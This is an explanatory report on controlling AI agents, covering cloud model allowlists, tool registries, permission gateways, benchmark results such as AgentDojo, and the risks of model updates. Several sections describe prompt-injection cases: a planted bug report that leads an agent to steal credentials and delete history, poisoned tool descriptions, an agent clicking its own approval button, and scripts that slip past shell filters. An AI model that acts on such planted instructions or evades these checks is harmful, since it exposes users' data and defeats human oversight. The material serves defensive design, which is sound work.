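*Governance through Service Control Policies*, which the US Census Bureau published on its own code-hosting site, lists the models that the Bureau's information security office had approved by 7 January 2026. They are four of Anthropic's Claude models (3 Haiku, the first version of 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5), two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Amazon's whole Titan family. The document also sets out an SCP that uses `NotResource`. The Bureau describes what it "will use", so the document confirms the approved list and the planned policy, but doesn't show that the policy is in force.

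Four of the models had also passed FedRAMP, the US government's security review for cloud services, in the previous year. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1, Claude 3 Haiku and the two Llama models as authorised for GovCloud, the part of AWS for US government work. This may be why the Bureau chose them, though it gives no reasons.

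The published policy misnames Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its pattern for the model begins `anthropic.claude-4-5-sonnet`, but AWS's name puts "sonnet" before the number. If the Bureau applied the policy as written, AWS would refuse a model the Bureau has approved. The Bureau warns that patterns must match exactly and says to try such policies on a test group of accounts first, which should reveal the problem.

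Another gap, which would be harder to notice, is that the policy permits every item of the type `provisioned-model`. These items are capacity that a customer has reserved for one model. The address of reserved capacity ends in an identifier instead of the model's name, so the policy can't use it to check whether the model is approved. Somebody with permission to reserve capacity could reserve it for an unapproved model, and the policy would allow the calls. The Bureau mentions a stricter method, which is to attach an "Approved" tag to each reservation and check for the tag, but says it is unlikely to use this method.

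The Bureau uses both GovCloud and ordinary AWS accounts. In GovCloud, staff still have to enable models by hand, which gives the Bureau a second chance to catch an error in the policy. Its ordinary accounts no longer have that step.

### Azure and Google Cloud

Azure has a built-in policy for approved models. An administrator enters publishers' names and model addresses that include a version number, then chooses whether Azure should refuse other deployments or only report them. Microsoft's example names OpenAI as a publisher and also lists version 3 of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Naming the publisher may allow all of its models, so an administrator who copies this example should test it by trying to deploy a different OpenAI model. Publishers' names are case-sensitive, so a wrong capital letter can block an approved model.

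The same policy covers Azure's model router, which picks a model for each request from a set the developer chose during setup. Microsoft's *Govern model router deployments with Azure Policy* explains that the setup page shows unapproved models but doesn't let developers select them, so that developers know which ones they could request. If a developer tries to include one another way, such as with a script, Azure rejects the whole deployment.

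Changes to the approved list take time to work. If the insurer withdraws a model at nine on Monday morning, Azure may not start refusing new deployments of it until a quarter past nine. Routers that already include the model may not appear as violations in the compliance view until nine on Tuesday, although an administrator can request an earlier scan. Azure only reports these violations, so somebody has to remove the model or delete the deployment. In an emergency, the insurer would do better to block the model at its gateway.

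A router also makes the configuration less definite. If it can choose among three approved models, an agent that makes several requests may use all three during one task. The insurer may have tested each model separately but not the combination. Restricting the router to one model avoids this problem but makes the router unnecessary.

Google's equivalent is an organisation-wide setting, `vertexai.allowedModels`. Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* says Google allows every model in its catalogue until a customer sets a policy. Each entry names one model and one action. The entry `publishers/google/models/gemini-3.5-flash:predict` lets people use that model, but retraining it requires a separate entry ending in `tune`. Administrators can't allow or deny a group of models, and a policy can hold at most 500 values. A blocklist for a large catalogue might come near that limit,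 but an allowlist rarely will.

The setting applies to everyone in the organisation, folder or project it covers. If the insurer wanted its fraud team to use a model that its marketing team may not use, it would have to put the two teams in separate projects. Somebody can also configure a project's policy to override the ones above it, so an examiner has to check the individual projects as well as the organisation's list.

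### How lists go wrong

Wildcards are the most common weakness in the published examples. AWS's example allowlist contains the entry `amazon.nova*`, which covers every current model in Amazon's Nova family and any that Amazon adds later, so new Nova models get through as easily as they would under a blocklist. The Census Bureau used both exact names and wildcards. Its entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet includes the release date, which keeps later releases out, but its entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ends with an asterisk. The Bureau says that wildcards are safer for whole families, because AWS sometimes changes version names, and that exact names suit teams that must stay on one version. Wildcards prevent some interruptions, but they also let in models that nobody has examined. Administrators can check for this by comparing the full model names in the call logs with the approval records.

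Wildcards can also loosen restrictions on location. Inference profile names begin with a regional prefix such as `us.` or `eu.`, and the Bureau's patterns accept any prefix, so the patterns control which models can run but not where those models process data.

When a supplier replaces the model behind an alias, the change is harder to detect because the request, the policy and the name in the log all stay the same. The customer will learn of it only from the supplier or from a change in the answers. Boettcher suggests regularly asking an AI system the same set of questions and checking the accuracy of its answers. This may catch a large change, but a small one could look like the ordinary variation between two runs.

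Older policies can miss calls made through new interfaces. AWS has added a second way to call Bedrock models, through a system called Mantle. AWS's reference lists the action for calling a model as `bedrock-mantle:CreateInference`, which a rule about `bedrock:*` doesn't cover. The permission applies to a project instead of a model, so a list of model addresses won't work, and the administrator has to write a separate condition that checks the model's name. The Census Bureau's policy includes only the older actions, so it wouldn't stop a call through Mantle.

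A team would still need permission to use Mantle, the new interface, but it may have been given broader access than anyone intended. A ready-made AWS policy allows calls in all of a customer's projects without naming any model. In August 2026, AWS began recommending the older interface for new applications where a model supports it, but some models reach Mantle first. The consulting firm Classmethod reports in *Investigating the Cause of access_denied Errors with GPT-5.6 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that GPT-5.6 arrived on Bedrock in July and on the older interface in August. Mantle also runs the OpenAI and Nvidia models that AWS, in *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), announced as authorised for government use, so agencies can't assume that Mantle is irrelevant to them. If no team needs it, the simplest remedy is to deny `bedrock-mantle:*` altogether.

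The list may not apply at all to models that an organisation imports or runs itself. AWS re:Post describes four ways to run models from the DeepSeek-R1 family on AWS. The controls it describes work for the two that use AWS's catalogues, but not if a team imports the weights into Bedrock or runs them on a rented server. The cloud provider treats a model on a rented server like any other program. Google's setting similarly doesn't cover models that customers have placed in their own registry.

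The article suggests searching AWS's activity logs for newly created models with "deepseek" in their settings, but this would miss a team that renamed the files. It is more reliable to limit who can import weights or rent servers powerful enough to run them. AWS customers can also set up a private hub, a catalogue of approved models, so their data scientists have less reason to look elsewhere.

An examiner can test a list by calling a model that isn't on it, but a refusal doesn't prove that the list works, because the account may not have access to the model anyway. Classmethod called GPT-5.6 Luna by five routes, four through the older interface and one through Mantle. All five failed before AWS released the model to the account, worked afterwards, and failed again when Classmethod attached an SCP that denied both interfaces. Both causes produced an "access denied" error code, but only the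 SCP refusals included the policy's address in the message.

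## Restricting tools and permissions

An approved model can still pay the wrong customer if its agent has a payment tool. The agent's tools and credentials determine what its requests can reach, whichever approved model makes them, so the tool list often matters more than the model list for agents that take actions.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who asks an agent to summarise recent bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them. It reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the project's history. It can do this because it has the developer's access to files, the network and the shell (the program that runs typed commands). A more careful model might have ignored the instructions. But whatever the model, confining the agent to the project folder would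 have stopped it from reading the credentials, and blocking its network access would have stopped it from sending them.

Limiting tools does little when an agent's answers are the product. If the insurer's agent only answers questions about what a policy covers, the worst it can do is give a wrong answer, and whether it does depends mostly on the model.

Security engineers try to give each program only the access its job requires, a principle known as least privilege. Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, states a version for agents that work on someone's behalf. If *P*ᵤ is the set of things a user may do and *P*ₐ is the set her agent may do, then

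*P*ₐ ⊂ *P*ᵤ

The agent's permissions are a strict subset of the user's, so the user can always do something the agent can't. For example, a claims manager might be able to close a disputed claim, while her agent can only prepare the paperwork. But if an agent has a powerful account of its own, a junior employee could use it to do things the employee isn't permitted to do. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a security design for agents that manage servers, recommends that tools allow only what the user and the agent are both permitted to do.

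### Admitting a tool to the registry

A tool registry is the platform's versioned catalogue of the tools agents may use. The insurer might require each tool to have an owner, a code review, a fixed version and a fixed description before adding it.

The owner is a named person or team that is responsible for the tool, approves changes to it and removes it when nobody needs it. Removal is easy to neglect. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on agent security and found the literature weak on how to withdraw a capability from an agent.

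The code review establishes what the tool does, including what it writes, which systems it contacts and which credential it uses. A tool called `get_customer` might also record each lookup in a marketing database, which would matter to whoever decides which agents can use it.

The model reads each tool's description when it decides which tool to call, so reviewers have to check the description, which they rarely worry about in ordinary software. Podala Narasimha points out that an attacker can hide instructions there. For example, the description of a harmless lookup tool might include an instruction to copy the customer's bank details into the "notes" field of every request. The tool's code would pass review because it only stores the notes it receives. The description can also affect how the model uses other tools, because all the tools' descriptions appear together in the model's input.

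The operator of an MCP server can change a tool's description after it has been reviewed and found harmless. The registry can store a hash of the approved name, description and input format, and the gateway can drop any tool that no longer matches. If another company runs the server, it can still change the tool's code without changing the description. For tools that move money or read medical records, the insurer would do better to run a reviewed copy itself. Even then, the tool's results may contain planted instructions, which a review at admission can't prevent.

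An allowlist of MCP servers is quicker to maintain than an allowlist of tools, but it is coarser, since one server may offer both lookup and deletion tools. Public registries list tens of thousands of servers, according to Chen and colleagues, so most organisations will review only the few they need. Pinning tools to approved versions also delays security fixes, because the insurer's agents keep using the faulty version until someone approves the new one.

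### Coding assistants

Coding assistants need separate attention because they have powerful built-in tools. Chen and colleagues list Claude Code and GitHub Copilot among the products that combine privileged execution with third-party extensions. An allowlist of MCP servers restricts the extensions but may leave the assistant's own file and shell tools unrestricted.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission system that an organisation can install as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers without changing the agent. The proxy can't control built-in tools that bypass MCP. Controlling those takes a few lines of code inside the agent, which a customer may be unable to add to a commercial product.

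Where the rules are stored also matters. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes an open-source tool of the same name that checks the actions of Claude Code, Cursor and similar assistants on the developer's own machine. Its default rules are in a file in the developer's home folder. That suits a developer who wants protection from mistakes, but an employer can't rely on rules that its staff can edit. The agent might be able to edit them too, if it has shell access and nothing protects the file. An organisation that wants the same limits for everyone could run its assistants on managed machines, store the rules where users can't edit them, and let the machines connect only to its gateway.

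### One call, from request to execution

Suppose a customer writes that the insurer charged her premium twice. An employee opens her record and asks the agent to resolve the complaint. The model reads the letter and the payment history, then outputs a request to call `issue_refund` with her customer number and an amount of $150. The harness passes the request to the gateway before any money moves.

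The gateway first checks that the session includes the refund tool and that the tool still matches its registry entry. It then reads the arguments in the request body and compares them with the tool's rule. Next, it checks that the employee may issue refunds. Finally, it checks the data context, meaning whose record the session has open and what else the agent has read. It then permits the call, refuses it or asks a person.

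A rule for this tool might look like this (the insurer and its limits are invented):

```
issue_refund(customer, amount)

refuse  if customer is not the one open in this session
refuse  if amount <= 0
refuse  if refunded + amount > overpaid
permit  if refunded + amount <= 200
ask     otherwise
```

The gateway reads the lines in order and stops at the first that applies. `overpaid` is the total the customer has paid beyond what she owed, and `refunded` is what the insurer has already returned to her. Both come from the payments database. If she overpaid by $150, the call goes through. If she overpaid by $600, the agent can refund the first $200 without asking. Splitting the rest into small payments doesn't get around the limit, because the rule counts the running total. The gateway has to reserve the amount as it checks, or two calls arriving together could both be checked against the old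 total and pass.

The tool has no argument for a bank account. It pays the account on file, so a letter requesting a different account can't redirect the money through this tool. However, the rule doesn't limit total losses. If someone tampered with the payment records of 3,000 customers, the agent could pay out $600,000 without a person reviewing any of the payments. A daily limit for the whole platform would cap these payouts.

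The gateway also needs a rule for which facts to trust. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that accepts facts only from tool results and user input, never from the model's own statements. If a letter leads the model to write that a director has approved the refund, the gate ignores the claim. But the letter may reach the agent through a tool, so the insurer still has to choose which parts of a tool's result count as facts. It should accept a balance from the payments database but not a sentence in a customer's letter.

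If the gateway permits the call, it adds the credential, which the model never sees, and runs the tool. If it refuses, it can return an error stating which rule blocked the call, so that the agent can try something else. If it asks an employee for approval, the employee should see the exact customer and amount, and the approval should cover that call only. Yu and colleagues cancel an approval once the agent has used it, even if the call fails, because an agent that keeps retrying can end up doing something the person didn't agree to.

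An approval button in the agent's own window may not be enough for large sums, since an agent that controls the computer could press it. Mouzouni's three-level scheme lets agents read and draft freely, requires a person to click before an internal message is sent, and requires a second factor for contracts and financial actions, on a separate channel that the agent can't read or write to. Mouzouni examined the published designs of four large agent platforms and found none that enforced this separation. In a small test on synthetic data, ordinary role-based permissions blocked four of five attacks and the three-level scheme blocked all five, though the scheme was designed to catch the one that ordinary permissions missed.

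The payment system should also enforce the limits, in case someone gets around the gateway. Podala Narasimha gives a similar rule for servers, under which agents may change how many copies of a program run but may not set the number to zero. The system that makes the change enforces the rule, so it holds even if an attacker steals the agent's credential and calls that system directly.

### Measured effects

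Most experiments on permission systems use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. Each test pairs a user's task with an instruction that an attacker has planted in something the agent will read. Researchers measure how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

Progent was an early system of this kind. It checks every call against rules on tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that a policy *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if

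*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent automatically applies changes that narrow permissions, but treats any other change as an expansion that needs approval. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the proposed permissions with the current ones, so a planted instruction may trick the language model into proposing wider permissions but can't make Progent apply them unnoticed. For example, if the task is to post a summary to Alice on Slack, the rule can be narrowed to messages addressed to her once the model learns her username. Following an instruction in an email to forward the whole inbox would require an expansion.

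On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it, according to Shi and colleagues. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate was 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. The AgentDojo agent used GPT-4o, and the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every later expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval, which suggests that the reviewer wouldn't be overwhelmed. Task completion fell slightly. Yu and colleagues quote a drop from 79.4% to 76.3% from an earlier version of the Progent paper.

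Yu and colleagues then ran Progent themselves on the banking tasks, using a smaller open model, and compared it with their own gate. Progent derives its rules from each user's request, while their gate uses fixed rules that a language model extracts beforehand from the organisation's written policy.

| Banking tasks | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
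| No restriction | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent, automatic rules | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| Gate from Yu and colleagues | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

These figures come from a company testing its own system. With only 16 user tasks, the gap between the two systems in tasks completed without an attack could be chance. Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved two requests to pay a bill, one of them "like last month". Neither request named the account to pay, so rules based on the request couldn't specify the recipient, and payments to the attacker's account went through. The gate stopped those attacks by allowing payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. But it also blocked payment of one of the two bills, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 tests, the agent sent the attacker's payment to a familiar recipient instead,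 which the gate's policy allowed.

Permission rules can also help when nobody is attacking. Yu and colleagues tested their gate on simulated airline customer service. Without the gate, 234 of the 353 calls that changed a booking or other record (66.3%) broke one of the airline's rules, compared with 3 of 116 with it. Compliant calls fell from 119 to 113, so the gate removed nearly all the violations and few of the legitimate changes. The 66.3% figure relies on a strict reading of the rule about customer confirmation, and a looser reading gives 36.8%.

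Restrictions may add less protection to newer models. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on another gateway, tested an allowlist of known payees with two current models, and neither fell for the attack even without the gateway. The paper reports that the gateway still blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which lowered task completion without an attack from 100% to 80%. There were only 20 tests per condition, and blocking a single payment could lower completion by 20 points only if the tests covered very few distinct tasks. Still, the result shows how a restriction can keep blocking legitimate work after a better model has removed most of the restriction's measured benefit. The test doesn't show whether the models would resist a more determined attacker.

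The rules themselves can be wrong. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules, 37% of its proposals for the airline and 13% for a shop had structural faults. One rule required customers to log in before any action, and so blocked the tools that log customers in. A phone company's system was supposed to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. The researchers caught this by replaying old conversations through the gate. The rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. The insurer could test its refund rule the same way before switching it on.

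Repairing a rule can also reduce task completion. On the Slack tasks, one rule checked for an argument that the tool didn't have, so it never blocked anything, and attacks got through in 15 of 105 tests. A broader rule stopped them all, but task completion fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### A formal comparison of Progent and Conseca

Conseca also writes rules for each task. Its planner, a language model, proposes actions, and an executor carries them out. A separate language model writes the rules from trusted information only, and ordinary code checks each action against them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) compares Conseca with Progent using cryptography-style definitions.

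They start with a predicate φ(prompt, context, result), which is true when the result is acceptable. A system is *p*-complete if it produces an acceptable result with probability at least *p* when nobody interferes. In the simplest security game, an attacker chooses the prompt and context and wins if φ is false. The attacker's advantage is

Adv = Pr(attacker wins) − (1 − *p*)

Subtracting 1 − *p* removes the failures that would have happened without an attack. If an agent fails 5% of ordinary tasks and an attacker can raise that to 30%, the attacker's advantage is 0.25. The system counts as secure if no efficient attacker can achieve an advantage greater than a small ε.

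Villa and colleagues then split the requirement in two, φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂, where φ₁ might be that the agent does no harm and φ₂ that it helps the customer. A "creative" component proposes a result meant to satisfy φ₂, and a "boring" component accepts or rejects it according to φ₁. By their Theorem 1, if each component is complete and secure for its own requirement, the combination is complete and secure for both.

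Conseca fits this pattern, with the planner as the creative part and the rule check as the boring one. Villa and colleagues are less satisfied with Progent because its rules change during a task, partly in response to tool results that an attacker may have written. They want a separate boring component to judge every proposed change. The current version of Progent partly meets this requirement, since its solver detects every change that would expand permissions. But someone else has to decide whether to allow the expansion, and in Progent's main experiments every expansion was approved.

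Conseca checks actions one at a time, and its planner reads everything, including planted instructions. An attacker who controls the planner could have it guess what the rules allow and propose a series of steps that look harmless individually but do damage together. Villa and colleagues also object to protecting one language model with rules written by another, since the model writing the rules may have the same vulnerabilities.

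None of this proves that either system is secure. The theorem assumes that both components are already secure, which nobody has shown for Progent or Conseca, and φ can't be implemented as a program, according to the paper. The theorem also requires the creative component to resist attack. A perfect filter could stop every improper refund, but an attacker who distracted the model could still keep a customer waiting for a proper one.

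### Shells and browsers

A tool list with the single entry "shell" may permit more than a list of 40 narrow tools, because a shell can run almost any program on the machine. A browser can also bypass limits set on other tools. If the insurer's agent can open the staff website while logged in as an employee, it can fill in the refund form there, and the $200 rule on `issue_refund` never applies.

AgentWall is meant to control a shell by checking each command against rules that allow it, block it or trigger a prompt. Aravind tried 14 actions and got the intended decision in 13. In the other case, `rm -rf /tmp/test`, which deletes a temporary folder, should have triggered a prompt. It was blocked by a rule against deleting the whole disk, `rm -rf /`, because both commands start with the same characters. The mistake was harmless, but it shows that matching text patterns is a poor way to determine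 what a command does. An agent could also put the deletion in a script and run the script, and a rule that matches `rm -rf` in the command wouldn't catch it. The test used only 14 chosen actions, so it gives little indication of how often this would happen.

A safer option is to replace the shell with narrow tools, such as one that runs the project's tests and one that searches its files. Each tool can have its own rule. The agent then can't do anything the designers didn't foresee, which is a real loss for programming, where much of the work is small, unforeseen jobs.

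If the agent needs a shell, Podala Narasimha would run it in a disposable sandbox with no credentials, a read-only system disk and limits on memory and processing. Ordinary containers share the core of the operating system with other programs, so a single fault there may let the agent's code escape. Stronger sandboxes put another layer between the code and the core, which slows programs that make many requests to the operating system.

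The platform can also refuse outgoing connections by default. In Podala Narasimha's example, the agent can reach only the gateway, the model and the service that looks up network addresses, while the sandbox usually has no outside connection. With these limits, the agent in the opening example could still have read the cloud credentials, but it couldn't have sent them to the attacker's address. It also couldn't have downloaded a missing software library or checked the current documentation. Each exception lets the agent do some of this work again but also gives data a possible way out, especially if the permitted site lets anyone post and read messages. The design comes with no measurements, so it's unknown how many tasks it would prevent.

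### Harmless tools in combination

Reading a customer's file and sending an email are both ordinary parts of insurance work. Together, they let an agent send the file to a stranger. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, argue that software therefore can't always judge a call on its own. Their system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result in a session, along with which of them may have influenced which. A policy can then refer to that history:

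```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This refuses action `a` if it sends something outside the organisation, may have been influenced by untrusted content, and may carry sensitive data. The last two labels spread, so if the agent reads a planted instruction, writes a note and later uses that note in an email, the email also counts as tainted.

Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE stopped about as many AgentDojo attacks as stricter data-tracking methods and let the agent complete substantially more tasks. Its guarantee depends on correct labels and a complete record. If a platform lets agents keep notes between sessions, it has to store the labels with the notes, or an instruction planted in one session could look trustworthy in a later one.

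Podala Narasimha recommends a related rule of thumb, which the programmer Simon Willison popularised and Meta later formalised. A session becomes especially dangerous when it combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate externally or change something. Removing any one of them limits the damage.

The insurer can't handle a claim without all three, because the claimant's letter is untrusted, her file is sensitive, and she expects a reply. FORGE treats anything the agent has already seen as a possible influence on what it does next, so the rule above would block every reply to a claimant. Having a person approve each reply would work, but it would remove much of the reason for having an agent, and people who approve hundreds of similar messages soon stop reading them.

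Someone has to write exceptions that fit the business. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests limits on combinations of tools, needed separate restrictions and a separate way of classifying actions for each part of AgentDojo. A rule written for banking may not identify sensitive office documents.

The insurer could avoid much of this with narrower tools. It could replace the general email tool with `reply_to_claimant`, which sends only to the address on file, and give the session a credential that reads only that claimant's records. A planted instruction could still make the agent write a bad reply, but it couldn't make the agent send the file to a stranger or include another customer's records. The agent also couldn't email the claimant's lawyer or the garage repairing her car, so an employee would have to send those emails.

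## Why a learned component cannot be approved like a specified one

When the insurer bought a new lookup program, it could skip retesting the claims page with it because the new contract refined the old one. It can't replace the model behind its claims agent that way. The argument has four steps:

1. Replacing a part without retesting the system around it requires a contract for that part.
2. A contract requires a specification.
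3. A language model has a specified interface format, but nobody has a complete specification of what it should output.
4. A new model can therefore pass the format check and still break the system.

The first step is hard to dispute. Companies often replace badly documented software and find that everything still works, but they find out by running it, which is a kind of testing.

A contract doesn't have to cover everything a part does, so the second step needs a qualification. A contract could guarantee only that the agent never refunds more than $200 without approval, and engineers could rely on that while knowing nothing about the quality of the agent's letters. The argument therefore applies to one property at a time. It rules out approving a whole model the way the insurer approved the lookup program, but it doesn't show how many useful properties somebody could specify.

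### Unclear tasks and uncheckable answers

*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024), a position paper mostly by Berkeley researchers, gives the fullest defence of the third step. It argues that developers can't build dependable systems from language models the way carmakers build cars from parts, because the models lack specifications. The paper distinguishes a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to check an answer. The task "solve *x*³ − *x* = 0" has both, since it states what to find and anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation.

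Many of the insurer's tasks are either unclear or hard to check. "Write the claimant a helpful reply" is unclear, because two experienced claims handlers could disagree about how much of the policy to explain. The insurer can make this task clearer by adding rules, such as a requirement to mention the deadline for appeals. "Find every clause in this policy that excludes flood damage" is clear enough, but checking the answer means reading the whole policy. A list of exclusions compiled by the insurer's lawyers would make the answer easier to check, but better instructions would not.

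Stoica and colleagues illustrate the problem with chatbots that failed in public. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot made up, and a Chevrolet chatbot agreed to sell a recent car for $1. A rule rejecting any offer below a minimum price would have stopped the Chevrolet sale, so even a partial specification can be useful.

Their argument rests on examples and comparisons with other kinds of engineering. They concede that most specifications of ordinary software are ambiguous too, and they consider tolerance for ambiguity one of the main strengths of language models. If the insurer could state the right reply to every possible letter, it might not need a model to write the replies.

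The interface format is the part that developers can specify completely. The insurer might require its model to output data like this:

```
{"decision": "pay", "amount": 150, "reason": "premium charged twice"}
```

Software can check that `decision` is one of three permitted words and that `amount` is a number. An answer with the amount 1500 would pass the same check.

An answer can even pass when no model produced it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines what happened to open-source applications when suppliers withdrew the models they used. In one, the error-handling code hid the failure by returning "Golden Retriever" for every request to identify a breed. Human coders found silent failures in 14 of 180 confirmed migrations, though most took other forms, such as an empty result or an apologetic chat message. Some replacements failed more visibly because the new model rejected settings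 that the old one had accepted.

Since 2024, some researchers have measured how much developers leave out of their instructions to models. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They put only some of the requirements in the prompt and checked the outputs for all of them. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. It was good at guessing format requirements but much worse at guessing conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather.

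Stating every requirement in the prompt didn't solve the problem, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the prompt grew longer. Yang and colleagues improved accuracy by 4.8% on average with software that chose which requirements to state and left out those the model already met. But this fits the prompt to one particular model. The next version may not meet the omitted requirements by default, and the prompt won't include them.

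Asking the model the same question several times doesn't reliably reveal a gap in the instructions either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on short programming tasks with information removed, having them attempt each task ten times. Depending on the model and the test set, all ten of a model's programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks. The model had settled on one interpretation, so the agreement between its programs didn't show that the task was clear.

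### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Test scores can't fill the gap left by a missing specification, because two models with the same score may differ on everything the test leaves out. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described this in 2020, before the current generation of chatbots, and called it underspecification. They trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing little more than its random starting values. The resulting models scored almost equally on ordinary test data but differed on unfamiliar inputs, such as eye scans from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The training data and the test had not determined which behaviour the developer would get. (Yang and colleagues use the same word for requirements missing from a prompt, which is a different problem.)

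*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gives an example from several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Given Rust code with tests inside it, Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 left out all the tests, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. All four could write correct Rust, so a benchmark that only checked whether the code worked would have missed the difference. Among the smaller Haiku models, Haiku 3 kept all the tests written inside Python documentation, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again.

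These versions differ in more than their random starting values, since Anthropic trained them separately. But the insurer's approver faces the same difficulty in both cases. Suppose two models each decide 950 of 1,000 old claims correctly, and those claims include hardly any letters from lawyers. Their equal scores are no reason to expect the two models to treat such letters alike.

### Changes in one part that affect another

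The lookup program's contract is also a boundary that limits how far a change can spread. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google warned that machine-learning systems lack such boundaries, summing up the problem as "changing anything changes everything". A model combines all its inputs, so changing one can alter how much the others matter. In an agent, the standing instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results all go into the same model input.

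*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the harness alone can matter by testing 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code with the same model. Each release attempted the same 50 bug-fixing tasks twice. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend, and some of the best results came from early releases. Part of that range is probably chance, because two runs of the same task with the same release had different outcomes about 12% of the time.

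The change in cost was clearer. Releases 0.1.4 and 0.1.5 came out a day apart and both solved 26% of tasks, but the later one used 52% more tokens, the word fragments that suppliers usually bill by. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents results to the model. Both changes passed all the project's automated checks. The average number of tool calls also rose from 7.3 to 10.6, so an insurer that capped each session at ten calls could have seen agents begin stopping before they finished their work.

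Ben Sghaier and colleagues linked drops in quality most often to changes to the code that communicates with the model and the code that decides what goes into its input. Changes to the security code were usually harmless. A platform owner might use this pattern to decide which updates need the most testing, although it comes from a single harness and doesn't prove that the changes caused the drops.

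The same improvement to a harness can also help one model more than another. *HarnessNet* (2026) automatically tuned a harness around a Qwen model and then replaced the model with two others. All three models had scored about the same on simulated household tasks with the untuned harness, but with the tuned one, a Gemma model solved 68.81% and a model called Ornith solved 49.54%. The paper counts this as a successful transfer, and both models did benefit. But Ornith did worse even though it is a direct descendant of the Qwen model, so being related to the original model was a poor guide to which replacement would suit the harness.

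Changing a tool can cause errors in agents that keep notes. In the experiments for *Experience Rot* (2026), most models made more mistakes when they relied on experience from before a tool changed. One model avoided this by reading back everything it wrote and correcting its errors. Every model succeeded in at least 97% of runs when the task message included the tool's documentation. The problem therefore looks manageable if the platform sends the new documentation to every agent that uses the tool.

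### New versions that fail on old cases

A supplier may advertise a new model version as better, and on average it may be. Researchers use the term negative flip for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that are lost:

NFR = Pr(new version wrong | old version right)

Suppose the insurer's old model decides 900 of 1,000 test claims correctly, and the new one fixes 70 of the old mistakes but makes 40 new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but the negative flip rate is 40/900, or 4.4%. Those 40 claims may include the ones somebody relied on when approving the old model.

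Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in five updates of small open models. The old versions solved between 121 and 296 of a set of short programming tasks, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. Even in the best case, an update broke more than one in 18 of the tasks the old version had solved.

Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer or a large difference between the two versions' word probabilities. No single sign worked best for every task type or every update. They suggest sending the riskiest cases back to the old model, but this requires keeping both models running. Measuring these signs also requires access to a model's internal calculations, which customers of a commercial service usually don't have.

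How much is lost in an update can depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge whether a document answers a search query. The update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 had a regression rate of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. The rate for Qwen 2.5 to 3.0 was 22.6%. A supplier can't publish one regression figure that holds for every customer, because customers use different prompts.

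Changing the model version is especially likely to worsen performance on requirements that nobody wrote down. When Yang and colleagues compared model versions, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the proportion for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

These experiments mostly measure single answers rather than whole agent sessions. In a session, a negative flip could do more damage because later steps build on the wrong answer, or less because the agent may detect the error and try again. The figures therefore show that updates can break things that used to work, but they don't predict how often the insurer's agents would fail.

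The insurer can't avoid updates for long by pinning its models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes a company that sells a question-answering system, reports that suppliers retire models about once a year. Every product built on a retired model then has to move to another.

### Contracts on the hand-off

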